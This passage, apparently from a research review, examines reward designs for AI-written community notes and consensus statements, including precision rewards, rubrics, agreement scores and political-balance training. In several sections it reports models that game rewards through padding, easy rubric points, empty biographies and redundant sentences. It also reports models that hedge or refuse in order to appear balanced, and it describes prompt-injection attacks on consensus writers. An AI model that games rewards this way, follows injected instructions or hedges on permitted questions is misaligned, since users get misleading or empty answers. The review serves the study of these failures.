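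The padded answer wins even when λ is 0, although the judge found it less relevant, because of the extra 1 in the precision term's denominator. That term gives the direct answer 3/4 and the padded one 10/11, a difference of 0.159, while relevance is worth only 0.1. The effect nearly disappears in longer answers. With 30 claims against 100, the direct answer would win with λ at 0 or 0.01 and lose with λ at 0.1, which fits the pattern of win rates that Chen and colleagues found. But a note on X has room for only a few claims, so a version of this reward for notes should divide by T instead of T + 1.

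The rubric reward also has a weakness. If one sentence in the direct answer lacked support, S would fall to 0 and the total to 0.46, below the padded answer's 0.66. Scoring the share of supported sentences would reduce the penalty for a single mistake.

### Points that are easy to earn

A rubric prevents padding only if the items it rewards are worth including in an answer. Many training rubrics are long checklists that add up the points for each item, so an answer can miss the most important item and make up the points with several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this problem in medical advice. Training on summed rubric points raised Qwen3-4B's score on rubrics of the same kind from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The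 trained model's answers were four times as long, but shortening them by 42% did not restore the score on the physicians' criteria.

A test on the untrained model's answers had already shown this incentive. Adding the name of a specific item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The proposed remedy sorts the points into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every point in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Training with these groups gave 35.0 on the rubrics and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Both scores are higher than with summed points, but the second is still well below the untrained model's.

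Rubrics can also reward padding because most of their criteria check whether something is present. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that model judges using a rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, while judges without one preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of these presence criteria met by the answers in this study rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The answers became longer and denser in claims, but less accurate, relevant and concise.

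The choice of judge matters as well as the list. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the medical points a model newly earned at each stage of training. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these points early in training and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to accept an answer that was on the right topic but did not make the required statement, and a vague note could pass in the same way.

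### Carrying these measures over to an agreement reward

An agreement reward would discourage padding even less than an accuracy reward does. Every added claim risks an error, which an accuracy reward would penalise, but a model rewarded for agreement can add uncontroversial facts without penalty because neither group objects to them. Li and Bakker also found that a note's length made no significant difference to its ratings. Some raters might complain that the additions are irrelevant, but a reward for each claim can easily outweigh a small drop in the note intercept, as the invented crime notes showed.

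Giving the claim count more weight would not lead writers to include the facts that an agreement reward discourages. Suppose a note has room for four claims, each claim earns w, and a contested claim lowers the note intercept by c. Replacing a contested claim with an uncontroversial one then raises the total reward by c, whatever w is. As long as the writer can find four uncontroversial facts, the highest-scoring note contains no contested ones. The padded crime note is an example.

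A rubric changes this calculation because it rewards only particular facts. If it gives v for the crime figures and nothing for the population, including the figures raises the total reward whenever v is greater than c. The most contested facts have the largest c, so a training team would have to set v high for required points or make those points a gate. A gate would also prevent easy points from making up for a missing essential one, a problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes.

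Deciding what the rubric should require is harder. For the bridge, almost anyone would choose the same two points. For the post about crime, the mayor's opponents might want the change since the mayor took office, while supporters might want the trend over ten years or a comparison with other cities. If one side wrote the list, the rubric would bring back the bias that the agreement reward was meant to remove. A language model could draft the points, and people from both groups would have to approve them before any note is written. The method of Li and colleagues would be less useful here, since a model cannot supply facts about very recent events from memory.

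A simpler safeguard would be to discount obvious facts. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write biographies full of statements such as that the subject is a person or is famous. These biographies scored 83.0% on FActScore, which measures precision, while the same model's normal biographies scored 54.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% this way.

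CORE starts from a list of statements that are true of almost any subject. It gives each claim the weight −log p, where p is the claim's probability given the listed statement that makes it most likely. A claim with p = 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.01, while one with p = 0.05 gets about 3. CORE uses these weights to choose which claims to check, and it never keeps two claims if one follows from the other. With this selection, the score for the normal biographies fell only to 49.6%, while the scores for the empty ones fell to 36.2% for the first model and 0.7% for GPT-2.

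In a note system, the list could hold claims that are true of almost any post on a subject, such as that police publish crime figures, and these would then earn almost nothing. The city's exact population would still get a high weight, because nobody could guess it from the topic, so the discount would need to be combined with a test of relevance. Jiang and colleagues allow for this by setting a claim's weight to zero if its sentence is irrelevant.

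Repetition needs a similar check. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for each reasoning sentence faithful to its source, and learned to write correct sentences that added no information. The remedy is to treat a correct sentence as redundant if it is too similar to an earlier one.

Even with a rubric, an agreement reward would also need a check on sources. When the rubric was the only reward, fewer than one in ten of Qwen's answers were fully supported. Cross-group approval would not reliably catch the errors, as the health notes that Wu and colleagues examined showed. The safest starting point is probably a reward that adds together agreement, coverage of required points and support from sources, with a minimum for each so that a high score on one cannot offset a failure on another.

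## Training models for agreement or political balance together with quality

Nobody appears to have trained a model with both a cross-group agreement reward and an informativeness requirement, but two kinds of research come close. One trains models to write statements that a group of people will endorse. The other trains models to treat left-wing and right-wing subjects alike, and uses another language model to judge how well they do it. That judge can rate a text as balanced even if people on both sides would reject it, so its scores don't measure cross-group approval.

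### Writing statements for a group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups of people in the United Kingdom to write short individual opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla then wrote statements meant to win the whole group's agreement, and participants rated each statement from 1 to 7, separately for agreement and for quality.

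The team fine-tuned Chinchilla on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6, ignoring agreement at this stage to keep a variety of positions. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model to predict, from a person's written opinion, which of two statements they would agree with more. For each new question, Chinchilla wrote 16 statements and the system picked the one with the highest predicted agreement.

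The system therefore used quality to filter the training examples but not to choose the final statement. It would pick the vaguest of the 16 statements if that one had the highest predicted agreement.

The system combined the members' predicted agreement with a formula from welfare economics. If u_i is the predicted agreement of member i and n is the number of members, the group's score is

W = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

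With α = 0, the group's score for a statement is the average of its members' scores, and as α grows it approaches the score of the least satisfied member. Suppose four members would give one statement a 7 and the fifth would give it a 1, while all five would give another statement a 5. The first statement has the higher average, 5.8 to 5, but the second scores higher when α is very large. The score therefore behaves like a cross-group agreement reward only when α is large. The main experiments used the average, and Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the rules. One reason may be that in about half of the rounds, everyone in the group started on the same side of the question.

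The researchers did test for one kind of uninformative statement, the stock statement that almost anyone would accept. In some rounds, they hid some members' opinions from the model. Agreement was 0.47 points lower among those members, so the statements did depend on what the group had written. Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower, which is not distinguishable from zero, so participants were not simply giving the same score for agreement and quality.

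A statement can fit its group's views and still leave out the most specific proposals. In the paper's example about speed limits, one participant wanted lower limits in built-up areas, another wanted lower limits in general, and a third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model wrote that the current limits were appropriate and that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about driving too fast, but it left out both proposals to lower limits. This is a single example, but Bakker and colleagues chose it at random from the questions that divided a group of three.

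Choosing statements by predicted agreement also raised their quality ratings, which is some evidence that it did not make them vaguer. However, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that people may rate a statement's quality higher because they agree with it.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tests the successor to this system, the Habermas Machine, in experiments with more than 5,000 people. The Habermas Machine predicts how each group member would rank the candidate statements, then uses these rankings to choose a winner in a simulated ranked-choice election. The members criticise the winning statement in writing, and the system produces revised statements that take the criticism into account.

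Participants again gave each statement two ratings, one for how strongly they endorsed it and one for how good its argument was regardless of their own opinion. But *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later account of the system, reports that the reward model predicts how much each member would agree with a statement, so quality again did not count toward the score that picks the winner. It also reports that the simulated election raised endorsement more than any other part of the system.

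In one experiment, a participant in each group acted as mediator and wrote a competing statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, endorsed it more strongly and rated its quality higher. A further test with 155 raters from outside the groups found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators'. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but the difference in endorsement remained after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length.

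This shows that a text chosen for agreement can still be informative. It does not show how much informativeness is lost by pursuing agreement, because the human mediators were pursuing it too, with a bonus for each statement the group preferred. As with Supernotes, measuring that loss would require comparing the winning candidates with the rejected ones.

The written criticism could work as an informativeness requirement, since members can say what a statement left out. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. In another experiment, groups ranked revisions that used their criticism above revisions that the system produced without it, even after the researchers controlled for length. Both results measure approval, so they don't establish whether the revisions were more specific.

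Some ways of scoring agreement directly favour short, predictable text. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, represent each person by a language model and build a statement piece by piece to maximise the score of the least satisfied person. A person's score is the sum of the log probabilities their model gives to the pieces. Log probabilities are never above zero, so each added piece lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. If each piece has a probability of one half, a ten-piece statement scores −6.9 and a twenty-piece statement scores −13.9. Unless the search fixes the length, this scoring penalises detail even when everyone would welcome it.

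### Subtracting similarity to generic text

A more recent reward includes a term that penalizes generic statements, though its purpose was security. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied what happens when a participant writes an instruction to the model instead of an opinion. In a discussion of Scottish independence, for example, the participant might tell the model to drop its task and explain why leaving the UK would be beneficial. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was supposed to write the same consensus statement as it would have without the attack.

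Its training reward was the sum of three parts. It earned 1 for using the required format and 1 for taking the position of the group's majority. The third part was

R = 2 × [cos(g, t) − cos(g, b)]

Here g, t and b are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. g represents the statement the model has just written, and t represents the target, a statement written without any attack. The baseline b is the average embedding of 3,000 other consensus statements. The cosine measures how similar two embeddings are, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

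The subtraction is useful because consensus statements resemble each other even when they are about different questions, so plain similarity to the target would give almost any of them a high score. The idea comes from *Shaping Explanations* (2025), which used it to train a model to write explanations. Explanations also tend to resemble each other.

Suppose the target opposes independence on economic grounds. A bland statement that the question is complex might have a similarity of 0.80 to both the target and the baseline. A specific statement might have similarities of 0.90 to the target and 0.60 to the baseline. Their similarities to the target differ by only 0.10, but the formula gives the bland statement 0 and the specific one 0.60.

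The formula can also encourage exaggeration. If every embedding has length 1, it simplifies to

R = 2 g · (t − b)

This is largest when g points in the direction from the generic text to the target, not when g matches the target. If the similarity between t and b is 0.60, an exact copy of the target scores 0.80, but the theoretical maximum is 1.79. There may be no real sentence that comes close to that maximum, but one that exaggerates what makes the target distinctive could still outscore the target.

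The full defence worked fairly well. Without it, attacks changed the position of 57.9% of the statements, for example from disagreement to agreement. Using a program to detect and remove attacks, and reducing each opinion to a position and a list of reasons, lowered this to 41.6%. Adding the training lowered it to 20.2%. But Gudiño-Rosero reports the effect of the training as a whole, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the subtraction contributed. The figures also measure only which position a statement took, not how specific it was. Even without an attack, the defended system took a different position from the original model in about 15% of cases.

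None of the three parts rewards cross-group agreement. In a group of five, a statement that agrees with three members earns full marks even if the other two reject it. The training also left out questions on which the group had no clear position, because including them made the reward unstable. A model would be most likely to write something vague on those questions.

A note writer could not use the whole formula, because a new post has no target note. It could still subtract the draft's similarity to the average note on the same subject from the predicted note intercept. Like the discount for obvious facts in *CORE*, this would penalise stock sentences but probably not the padded crime note.

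### Rewarding balance and helpfulness

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a single training run to try to make a model treat matched political subjects alike without becoming more cautious. In their example of unequal treatment, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity when asked, but declined to attack Islam and offered a shorter, more hedged critique instead.

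They argue that rewarding either goal alone can lead to a different kind of reward hacking. A model rewarded only for balance can hedge, refuse or present both sides without answering the question, while one rewarded only for helpfulness can adopt whatever slant the user asks for. Their main results compare the combined training with no training, and this comparison does not show how serious either problem would be in practice.

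Qwen3-14B was trained on about 1,000 prompts. Half were open-ended requests of the form "Tell me about [topic]." For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two anchor answers in advance, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. During training, Gemini placed the model's answer between them on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as balanced. It also rated the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 2.

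The reward converts both marks into points and multiplies them. A balanced answer gets 4 points, a slightly slanted one 2, and a strongly slanted one 1. For helpfulness, a broken answer gets 0, fence-sitting gets 1 and a substantive answer gets 3. The possible rewards are:

| | Broken | Fence-sitting | Substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Slight slant | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong slant | 0 | 1 | 3 |

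A substantive answer with a slight slant earns more than balanced fence-sitting, which earns more than a substantive answer with a strong slant. Because the reward multiplies the points for helpfulness and balance, a balanced but broken answer earns nothing. If the reward added the points, that answer would get 4, the same as a substantive answer with a strong slant. Fence-sitting still earns something, so helpfulness reduces the reward to zero only for the worst answers and scales it for the others.

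The remaining prompts asked how good or how bad a particular policy, movement or person is. On these, a different judge prompt marked helpfulness alone, from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a direct and thoughtful answer:

| Helpfulness mark | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

A partly helpful answer therefore loses points, and only a mark of 4 or 5 gives a positive reward. This half of the training does not penalise slant, because the user has asked for one side of the case.

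Phan and colleagues tested the result on 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and 1,000 pairs of requests. GPT-5.5 compared the two answers in each pair, checking for 38 techniques that can slant a text, such as hedging more on one side. It also rated each answer's helpfulness. Training raised the balance score, which they call Sentiment Consistency, from 20.9% to 61.5%, and the helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. After training, both scores were higher than those of any commercial model they tested.

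Despite its name, the Helpfulness Consistency score measures the average level of help, not whether left-wing and right-wing subjects get the same level. A model that scored 100% on left-wing subjects and 50% on right-wing ones would get 75%, as would a model that scored 75% on both. This hardly matters for the trained model, because with an average of 95.1%, neither side can be much below 90%.

The scores also depend on the judge. When DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the same answers, the trained model scored 45.2% for balance and 87.1% for helpfulness. It still had the highest average under each of the four judges, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

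Language models made all of these judgements. In the training, "balanced" means halfway between two slanted answers by Gemini, and Phan and colleagues point out that any asymmetry in those answers would carry over to the trained model. They also say the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus. Socialists and free-market supporters might both reject an answer halfway between their positions, or both accept a firm answer that includes the facts each side cares about. Researchers could test this by asking people from both groups to rate the model's answers from before and after training.

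Another weakness of a single left-to-right scale is that an answer can land in the middle by arguing both sides well or by arguing neither. Phan and colleagues rely on the helpfulness mark to tell these apart. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) instead score liberal and conservative argument as separate items in a long rubric, which they derived from the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. An answer that develops both sides scores high on both items, while an empty one scores low on both.

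Gaebler and colleagues used these items to move models left or right rather than to balance them. Their reward is a weighted sum, so even with positive weights on both items, a long liberal argument could make up for a missing conservative one. Rewarding the lower of the two scores would prevent this. For arguments, that would be the closest equivalent to requiring approval from both groups.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

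Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in 2025 that also uses paired requests from opposing sides. A model passes a pair if it helps with both requests, or if it declines both when they are unacceptable. Because equal refusals can count as even-handed, Anthropic reports refusals separately. It also reports, as "opposing perspectives", how often a model volunteers caveats or counterarguments when the user asked for only one side.

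Phan and colleagues ran both Anthropic's test and their own. In the table, the balance and helpfulness columns come from their test, and the other three come from Anthropic's. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Balance | Helpfulness | Even-handedness | Refusals | Opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 | 0 | 43 |
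| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 | 1 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 90 | 3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 | 8 | 37 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 | 7 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 | 10 | 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have the same even-handedness score but differ by 12 points on helpfulness, so even-handedness alone would miss much of the difference in how fully they answer. Refusal rates also miss it, because a model can answer and still hedge heavily. Counting opposing perspectives does not reliably identify hedging, because a substantive answer can also mention the other side. The trained model volunteered opposing perspectives slightly more often than before training, although its helpfulness score had nearly doubled.

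OpenAI's test, also from 2025, scores individual answers for five kinds of bias. According to Phan and colleagues, it does not compare how helpful a model is on paired requests. The test could therefore miss a model that answers cautiously about one party and much more boldly about the other, because the cautious answer might look reasonable by itself.

Anthropic also gives the web version of Claude written instructions on even-handedness. When Phan and colleagues added these instructions to their requests to Claude Opus 4.7, balance rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. This is the clearest sign in their study that asking for balance alone can make answers less helpful.

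Part of that loss may reflect what the judge counts as helpful. Without the instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% on helpfulness for requests to argue that something is good or bad, but 38.9% for requests to "tell me how good" or how bad it is. Someone who asks how good capitalism is may want an honest assessment and prefer an answer that covers both sides. Such an answer would also suit a note system if the evidence were mixed.

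### Decisive answers that are no better founded

Rewarding good arguments might discourage fence-sitting more directly. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this on moral questions in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, using Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and ruled out easy compromises by checking with a logic program that, as formalised, no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model then argued each dilemma from five ethical theories in turn, including utilitarianism.

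For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and then judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, with a deduction for being longer than the others.

The judge was reasonably good at recognising strong arguments. Given pairs of arguments written by people, it picked the one that human raters preferred in 78.5% of the pairs where its choice did not depend on the order of the arguments. This rose to 93.3% where the human preference was strongest.

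Training made the model much more decisive, but its judgement did not improve:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options are reversed, on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

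The trained model also used words such as "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "though" less often. The reward favoured words of obligation more than any other stylistic feature the researchers tracked. When a larger model rescored the advice, it also rated the trained model as more direct and as accepting users' framing more often.

Prompting without training could produce the same pattern. Given four chosen examples, the original model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of reversed pairs but accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. These results come from one small model with one training run per setup, and no person rated the trained model's arguments. Still, the more decisive behaviour appeared in all three versions of the training, and accuracy on the fables never returned to its original level.

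This matters for any informativeness requirement that rewards a clear answer. Phan and colleagues used helpfulness marks that penalise hedging, but their reward has no separate term for correctness. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes the easiest premise, the one in the prompt. For a note writer, that premise would often be the claim in the post. Asked about the post on violent crime, such a model might argue firmly about whether the mayor was to blame for the doubling without checking whether crime had doubled.

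## Seeking agreement on facts instead of conclusions

People who reject a text's conclusion often accept most of the facts in it. A single rating of the whole text hides this, because someone who agrees with four sentences out of five has to approve or reject all five together. Asking raters about each statement separately could reveal this agreement. It would also give writers less reason to be vague, since they could report a specific figure without having to persuade both sides to accept a conclusion.

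The method has four steps:

1. A model or an editor splits a draft answer into separate statements that each make sense alone.
2. People from each group see every statement with its source and say whether it is true, false or something they don't know.
3. The system keeps a statement if enough people in every group accept it and it is specific and relevant.
4. The final text states those facts plainly. It leaves the verdict open or reports who holds which view.

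Nobody appears to have used the whole procedure in a note system or as a training reward, though most of its parts have precedents.

Separating facts from conclusions takes care. "The congestion charge cut traffic by 14%" combines a measured drop with a claim about its cause. Someone who trusts the measurement but thinks roadworks kept drivers away has to reject the whole sentence, and the system loses a figure that nobody disputed. The question raters answer also matters. X asks whether a note is helpful, and a rater can honestly call a true statement unhelpful because it supports the other side. Raters have less room to do this when they are asked whether the statement is true.

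### A disputed congestion charge

Suppose a city has charged drivers to enter its centre for a year and must now decide whether to continue. A hundred centre residents and a hundred suburban commuters, two groups that usually disagree about transport, judge the statements in a draft answer. The system keeps a specific statement if at least 70% of each group accept it. The figures are invented.

| Statement | Residents who accept it | Commuters who accept it | Result |
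|---|---|---|---|
| Transport is important to the city | 98% | 97% | Dropped as too general |
| 14% fewer cars entered the centre than in the year before | 94% | 81% | Kept |
| The charge raised £38 million | 91% | 88% | Kept |
| Running the scheme cost £11 million | 82% | 93% | Kept |
| Sales in city-centre shops fell by 3% | 76% | 92% | Kept |
| The charge caused the fall in traffic | 90% | 48% | Attributed |
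| The charge caused the fall in sales | 22% | 79% | Attributed |
| The city should keep the charge | 88% | 12% | Attributed |

The system could then write:

"In the first year of the charge, 14% fewer cars entered the city centre, and sales in its shops fell by 3%. The charge raised £38 million and cost £11 million to run. Most residents surveyed credit it with the lighter traffic, as do about half of commuters. Most commuters blame it for the lost sales. Most residents want to keep the charge, but few commuters do."

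A system looking for one sentence that both groups like might instead produce "The congestion charge has brought both benefits and costs, and the city should keep its effects under review." If 93% of residents and 90% of commuters accept this sentence, it beats all four facts on approval from the less favourable group. But a reader learns almost nothing from it, because someone could have written it before the charge began.

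A reader can work out from the longer answer that the scheme made £27 million after running costs. The reader also learns that the two groups mostly accept the traffic and sales figures but disagree about what caused them, which suggests what to look up next, such as whether sales also fell in nearby cities without a charge.

A single vote on the longer text could easily have failed. If people approve a text only when they accept everything in it, at most 12% of commuters would approve one that includes "the city should keep the charge". With only the four kept facts, their approval could range from 54% to 81%, depending on whether the same commuters reject several facts or different commuters each reject one. So a purely factual text can miss the 70% threshold even though each fact passes on its own. Real raters are more forgiving than this, but the calculation shows why asking about each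 claim separately can help even after a writer has removed all opinion.

Attribution also changes what people agree to. Commuters can disagree that the city should keep the charge and still accept that most residents want to keep it. The second statement is a factual claim about opinion that a survey can check. People would also agree that "some people support the charge", but that statement leaves out who the supporters are and how many there are.

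### Precedents in note systems, consultations and Wikipedia

Community Notes already discourages opinion. In its guidance, X asks writers to use neutral language, and opinion counts against a note in both the rating tags and the ClaimOpinion model that Miller and colleagues describe. But X has adopted only the preference for facts, not the separate votes, so raters still judge each note as a whole.

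Polis, an open-source program for public consultations, has the separate votes. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They cannot reply to a statement, though they can submit another one. The software then groups people who vote alike. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe a score for finding statements that all the groups support. If A of the N people in a group who voted on a statement agreed with it, the group's estimated agreement is

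(A + 1) / (N + 2)

The score is the product of these estimates across groups. The added numbers keep a statement with two votes, both in favour, at 0.75 instead of 1. Because the score is a product, strong support in one group cannot make up for near-total rejection in another. In the congestion example, the fall in traffic scores 0.75 and keeping the charge scores 0.11. "Transport is important to the city" scores 0.93, higher than any of the useful facts, so voting on separate statements doesn't remove the need for an informativeness requirement.

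The best-known use of Polis was a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on how to regulate Uber. Participants divided into groups for and against the company but agreed on matters such as passenger insurance. This is good evidence that separate votes can reveal agreement within a polarised dispute. However, most of the agreement was about what the government should do rather than about facts. Polis also doesn't check whether statements are true, so a false statement that everybody believes would score very well.

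Wikipedia has long experience with the final step. Under its neutrality policy, editors should state uncontested facts directly and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. In the policy's example, an editor should not write that a baseball player is the best, but may report that named experts have praised the player's skills. Editors should also not present a fact as somebody's opinion when reliable sources do not seriously dispute it. Without that rule, editors could easily introduce falsehoods by attributing them, since "some residents say the traffic count was faked" could be true even if the count was accurate.

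Wikipedia editors are supposed to decide what is contested by checking reliable sources, rather than by polling opposing groups as Polis does. They give each view space according to its prominence in those sources, so a large group of readers cannot turn a fact into an opinion merely by rejecting it. Some evidence suggests that people with opposing politics can work together under these rules. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) found that articles with politically mixed teams of editors tended to be of higher quality than those with one-sided or moderate teams, but it did not isolate the effect of the attribution rule.

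### Agreement on facts and on verdicts across parties

The most direct test would give supporters of opposing parties the same answer, once as separate facts and once as a verdict, and compare how much they agree on each version. No published experiment appears to do this for notes or model answers, but several political science studies have run similar tests.

*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) tested fact-checks of Donald Trump during the 2016 presidential campaign, including one on what he said about crime in his convention speech. The fact-checks made people's factual beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on what they thought of him. A note that gave the crime figures might therefore have won some agreement from his supporters, while one that called him dishonest probably would not have.

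Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007) found a similar split in *Same Facts, Different Interpretations*, which followed opinion during the Iraq war. As American deaths rose, people in both parties raised their estimates of the death toll, but strong Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to call it large. Wojcik and colleagues suspected some readers of conceding a factual point while still calling the post accurate, and those readers may have been doing much the same.

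Even so, partisans often give different answers to factual questions, partly, perhaps, to cheer for their side. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans. *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (Berinsky, 2018) found little sign that people who endorsed political rumours were only pretending to believe them. If both results hold, rewarding honest answers would help more with economic statistics than with rumours of stolen elections. X's Rating Impact score would not provide that reward, because contributors earn it by matching a note's final status, which can be wrong.

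People also have trouble telling facts from opinions. For *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), the Pew Research Center asked American adults to sort five factual statements and five opinions. Only 26% classified all the factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all the opinions correctly. Members of both parties were more likely to call a statement factual if it favoured their side. Letting raters decide which statements count as facts therefore seems unwise. Editors or a model could classify the statements instead, and raters could judge only whether the factual ones are true.

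### Facts selected to mislead

A set of true statements can leave a false impression. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, Renée DiResta (2026), who has studied rumours over several election cycles, describes an example from the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026.

On the night of 3 June, the Associated Press's automated results feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, including Karen Bass and Nithya Raman. A minute later it added the votes for another group, including Spencer Pratt, the prominent conservative challenger. Across the two updates, Pratt received 21,870 votes, Bass 12,850 and Raman 9,521. Someone took a screenshot between the updates, and posts with millions of views claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes.

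X's collaborative notes tool checked the screenshot instead of the claim. Citing NBC News and Wikipedia, its note on the original viral post said the results showed a batch in which Pratt gained no votes while others did. This roughly matched what news sites had briefly displayed but gave a false picture of the count. Later versions were accurate, and the misleading ones never got enough agreement for X to show them.

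Separate votes would not reliably catch this kind of note, because people on both sides could truthfully agree that the page had shown no new votes for Pratt. One obvious fix is to let each group add facts it thinks are missing, as Polis participants can, and vote on those too. In this case, someone could add that his votes appeared a minute later. A list of required points that both groups had approved could also reveal the omission.

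The acceptance threshold can make the selection one-sided. In the congestion example, raising it from 70% to 80% would exclude the fall in shop sales, which only 76% of residents accepted, and keep the other three facts. The answer would mention lighter traffic and the money raised, but not the lost sales. Although the same threshold applies to every statement, it removes whichever facts one group finds hardest to accept. The system could reduce this bias by reporting that a sales figure exists and that some residents dispute it.

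### Facts that do not answer the question

Someone who asks whether the city should keep its charge may be disappointed to get four figures and a summary of opinion, but facts alone can't settle the question, because the answer depends on how much a person values lighter traffic against trade in the shops. A system can offer more by testing whether both groups accept conditional statements. For example, residents and commuters might both accept that "if sales fell just as much in nearby cities without a charge, the charge is probably not to blame." That would bring the reader closer to an answer without taking a side.

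The objection is stronger when the facts settle the question. In the invented crime example, the two police figures show a rise of 10%, not a doubling. A note that gave both figures without saying that the claim was false would make it look like a reasonable opinion. The system should therefore state any conclusion that follows from the agreed facts by arithmetic or simple logic, and leave open only what depends on values or missing evidence. If some raters accept both numbers but still reject the conclusion, publishing the calculation is better than publishing "views differ on whether crime doubled".

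### When people contest the facts themselves

The Los Angeles rumour is a much harder case for this method, because the disputed point was a simple fact with a public record. *Ballot Drop Did NOT Give Spencer Pratt ZERO Out Of 24,000 Votes* (Duke, 2026) cites the Los Angeles Times's explanation of the one-minute lag. The city's top federal prosecutor, who worked for Trump's Justice Department, reviewed the claim and called it false.

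DiResta examined the Community Notes data available on 10 June and found 60 notes on 29 posts making the claim, which had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes refuted the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results page, and eight argued that it was true. None of the 60 reached Helpful status. A university dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones classed nearly all of them as deadlocked. In October 2026, DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* returned to the case, reporting that fact-checkers had covered the story quickly and that neither human nor AI notes had cleared the rating process.

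DiResta concludes that raters could not agree on verifiable facts, and that a committed political group can effectively veto a basic correction. In her view, the algorithm works very well on scams, miracle cures and other claims that no party has a stake in. The ratings show only that raters did not agree the notes were helpful. Some may have accepted the vote totals but disliked the word "false", or thought the notes implied that the whole election was clean. But many people wrote these notes, citing several different sources, so poor wording is unlikely to explain every failure.

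Raters could help settle this by voting separately on three claims about the Los Angeles election: that the feed updated Bass and Raman a minute before Pratt, that county records show votes for Pratt in every update, and that the election was fair. If Pratt's supporters accepted the first two and rejected the third, X could publish the correction without asking them to trust the election. If they rejected all three, splitting the note would achieve nothing.

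The second result seems quite possible. Commuters can accept that traffic fell and still oppose the charge, but anyone who accepts that Pratt received votes in every update has to give up the rumour. When one fact settles a dispute, people have as much reason to reject the fact as to reject the conclusion. The method is therefore likely to work best where people can accept the facts without changing their conclusions.

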